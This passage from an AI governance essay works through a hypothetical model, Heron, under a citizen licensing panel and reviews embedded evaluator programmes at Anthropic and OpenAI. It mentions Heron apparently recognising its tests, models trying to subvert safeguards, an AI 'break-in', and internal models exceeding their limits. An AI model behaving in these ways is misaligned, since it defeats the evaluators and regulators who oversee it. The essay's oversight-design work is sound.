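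With invented but plausible numbers, this caseload is manageable. Suppose there are two open-weight releases, three disagreements between testers and four large scale-ups a year. At 20 hours each, these nine cases take 180 hours, and setting the annual conditions takes another 60. If each panel sits for 120 hours, the country needs two panels, or three if testers disagree twice as often. Giving 15 training runs a full hearing each would require eight.

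### Heron under this design

In October, the panel sets its conditions for the coming year. Larkfield must pause training and report back if any saved copy of a model scores above 60% on the hacking test. Before each hacking test, an inspector must confirm that the test environment is sealed. A new model may not help train its successor until both teams have tested it.

The panel also sets limits on risk. For an open-weight release, it uses the 4.8% from the earlier figures. For hosted access, it assumes that Larkfield would notice the harm and act only after half of the 2,000 of damage, so the limit is

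$$\frac{100}{100+1{,}000} \approx 9.1\%.$$

Larkfield applies in November. At 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, Heron is within the approved class, so inspectors check the plan and training starts in December without a hearing. A copy saved in February scores 56%, and the run continues. Larkfield finishes Heron in March. In May, an outside evaluator working at Larkfield notices that a test environment is connected to the internet, and the chief inspector halts all hacking tests that afternoon. Larkfield fixes the problem and the tests resume four days later.

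When Larkfield applies for release in October, one team puts the chance that Heron is harmful at 2.4%. The other thinks Heron sometimes recognised the tests and puts it at 5.2%. Both figures are below 9.1%, so the disagreement does not affect the decision and Larkfield can offer hosted access to up to a million users.

The following spring, Larkfield asks to publish the weights. The panel has to hear this case, and the disagreement now matters because the 4.8% limit is between the two estimates. Members question both teams about how often Heron suspected it was being tested. The panel refuses the request and invites Larkfield to apply again when there is better evidence. Larkfield also wants to give Heron an email account and make Heron available to everyone with a phone. The panel allows the wider access but not the email account.

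The panel has spent 40 hours on Heron, plus a share of the 60 hours it spent on the whole class. Separate 60-hour hearings on training, hosted release, the weights and the scale-up would have taken 240 hours.

The design fails if both teams make the same mistake. If neither had noticed that Heron recognised the tests, both might have reported 2.4%. The panel would still have heard the application to publish the weights, but it would have seen no disagreement between the teams to suggest a problem. The teams should therefore use different methods, and a third team should occasionally repeat their work.

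### Evaluators inside the companies

Between October sittings, the panel would depend on what other people noticed at Larkfield. On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess training as well as finished models. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI within hours.

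This could fill the largest gap in the evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Evaluators working at Larkfield could report such problems to the panel while there was still time to act.

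The two companies have carried out the promise differently. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started work at Anthropic and would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got company equipment and could use internal tools, but that Anthropic kept the right to redact some sensitive findings.

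These terms are already better than earlier ones. For the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not. For a later review, METR also got extensive non-public data and could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

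In that later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Specialists can settle a disagreement like this if crossing the threshold only means more frequent testing, but the panel should hear both sides if it means stopping a training run. METR published its view on 5 November, almost four months after the date it had assessed, so a panel would need to hear about such doubts well before the final report.

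OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to subvert safeguards during training, tests or internal use, and check whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

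Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six-week pilot is not comparable to employee-like access. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They may not publish results about internal-only models, but the full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The same limit on publication would deprive a citizen panel of some of the most useful evidence, because outsiders know least about the models that Larkfield uses only internally. The law could instead require evaluators to give their full findings to the 12 panel members who read confidential files.

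An AI safety researcher told NPR that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal messaging system (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

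*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a more basic objection. METR has too few staff, it shares a research centre with some AI company employees, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The bank supervisors to whom Amodei compared the evaluators represent a government that can punish the bank. The objection about authority seems right, even if METR's staff are scrupulously honest. It would be much weaker if the law guaranteed access and a public levy paid the evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has since proposed five principles for legislation, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators as one of them.

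### Delay and rubber stamps

Several approval points could delay a model much more than one would. Three four-month reviews in a row would hold Heron up for a year, long enough for rivals to release several newer models. Mistakes add up too. If each of three reviews wrongly refuses 10% of safe models, and the mistakes are independent, the share of safe models that get through is

$$0.9^3 \approx 73\%.$$

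The design avoids some of this. Inspectors can check the training plan while Larkfield is still negotiating for chips, the release tests take 30 days, and existing customers keep their access while the panel considers a scale-up. Heron would therefore reach its first customers about a month late if the testers agreed, and two and a half months late if they disagreed and the panel used all its time. That is still a serious delay for a company whose rivals are not waiting, so the panel should review its conditions each year and drop any that have never changed a decision.

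Approval at one point can also turn the next approval into a formality, because Larkfield will use the first to argue for the second. Inspectors who approved the training run may be reluctant to admit they missed something, much as the students in Staw's experiment put more money into their own bad choices. The design reduces this pressure by giving the release tests to different people and by approving a class of runs instead of Heron itself.

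A check can still become routine if specialists approve everything for two years. To guard against this, the panel could choose two approved hosted releases a year by lottery and hear them in full. With 15 releases a year, each would have about a 13% chance of a second hearing. This would catch few individual mistakes, but it would show whether the specialists and the panel judged cases by the same standard.

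### Company influence and foreign models

Companies can influence what reaches the panel by controlling who assesses their systems and what those assessors see. In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use, but the panel should hear about the flaw straight away.

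Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined that month to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. Casar, a member of Congress, had also asked the company how often in the past year its internal models had acted outside the limits set for them. He complained that its reply did not address the question and that it had not released the logs he requested (Casar, 2026). A panel would have no more success unless its inspectors had a legal right to the records.

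Larkfield could also avoid a hearing by dividing a large scale-up into small ones. If the panel's limit is a million users and Larkfield may add 10% at a time without a hearing, eight increases would more than double the number of users. The rule should therefore apply to all changes since the panel's last decision combined. Larkfield could still dispute whether two tools together create a new kind of risk, which is one reason to let 20 panel members call in a case.

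Foreign developers are harder to regulate. The panel's country could refuse to let a foreign company sell access to an untested model there, and a compute licence would cover foreign companies that rent chips in the country. According to Quartz (2026), Amodei argued in July 2026 that every sufficiently capable model should undergo mandatory testing before release, wherever it comes from and whether its weights are open or closed. But a national law cannot stop a company abroad from training a model and publishing the weights.

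Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research. Verification is central to their plan because the parties do not trust one another. A panel's annual conditions would be easier to include in such an agreement than its decisions on particular models, since another country could adopt the same computing limit without accepting a foreign panel's opinion of Heron. As Landemore and Tang argue, evaluators hired by the companies would not be enough for verification.

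Without an agreement, the panel would have to take foreign models into account. Suppose a company abroad publishes weights that are about as capable as Heron's. Attackers could use those instead, so publishing Heron might add only 200 of damage rather than 2,000. The acceptable risk would then rise from 4.8% to 33%, and the panel could approve a release it had previously refused. Larkfield would have an incentive to exaggerate the foreign model's abilities, so the panel should reopen the case only after both testing teams had compared the two models.
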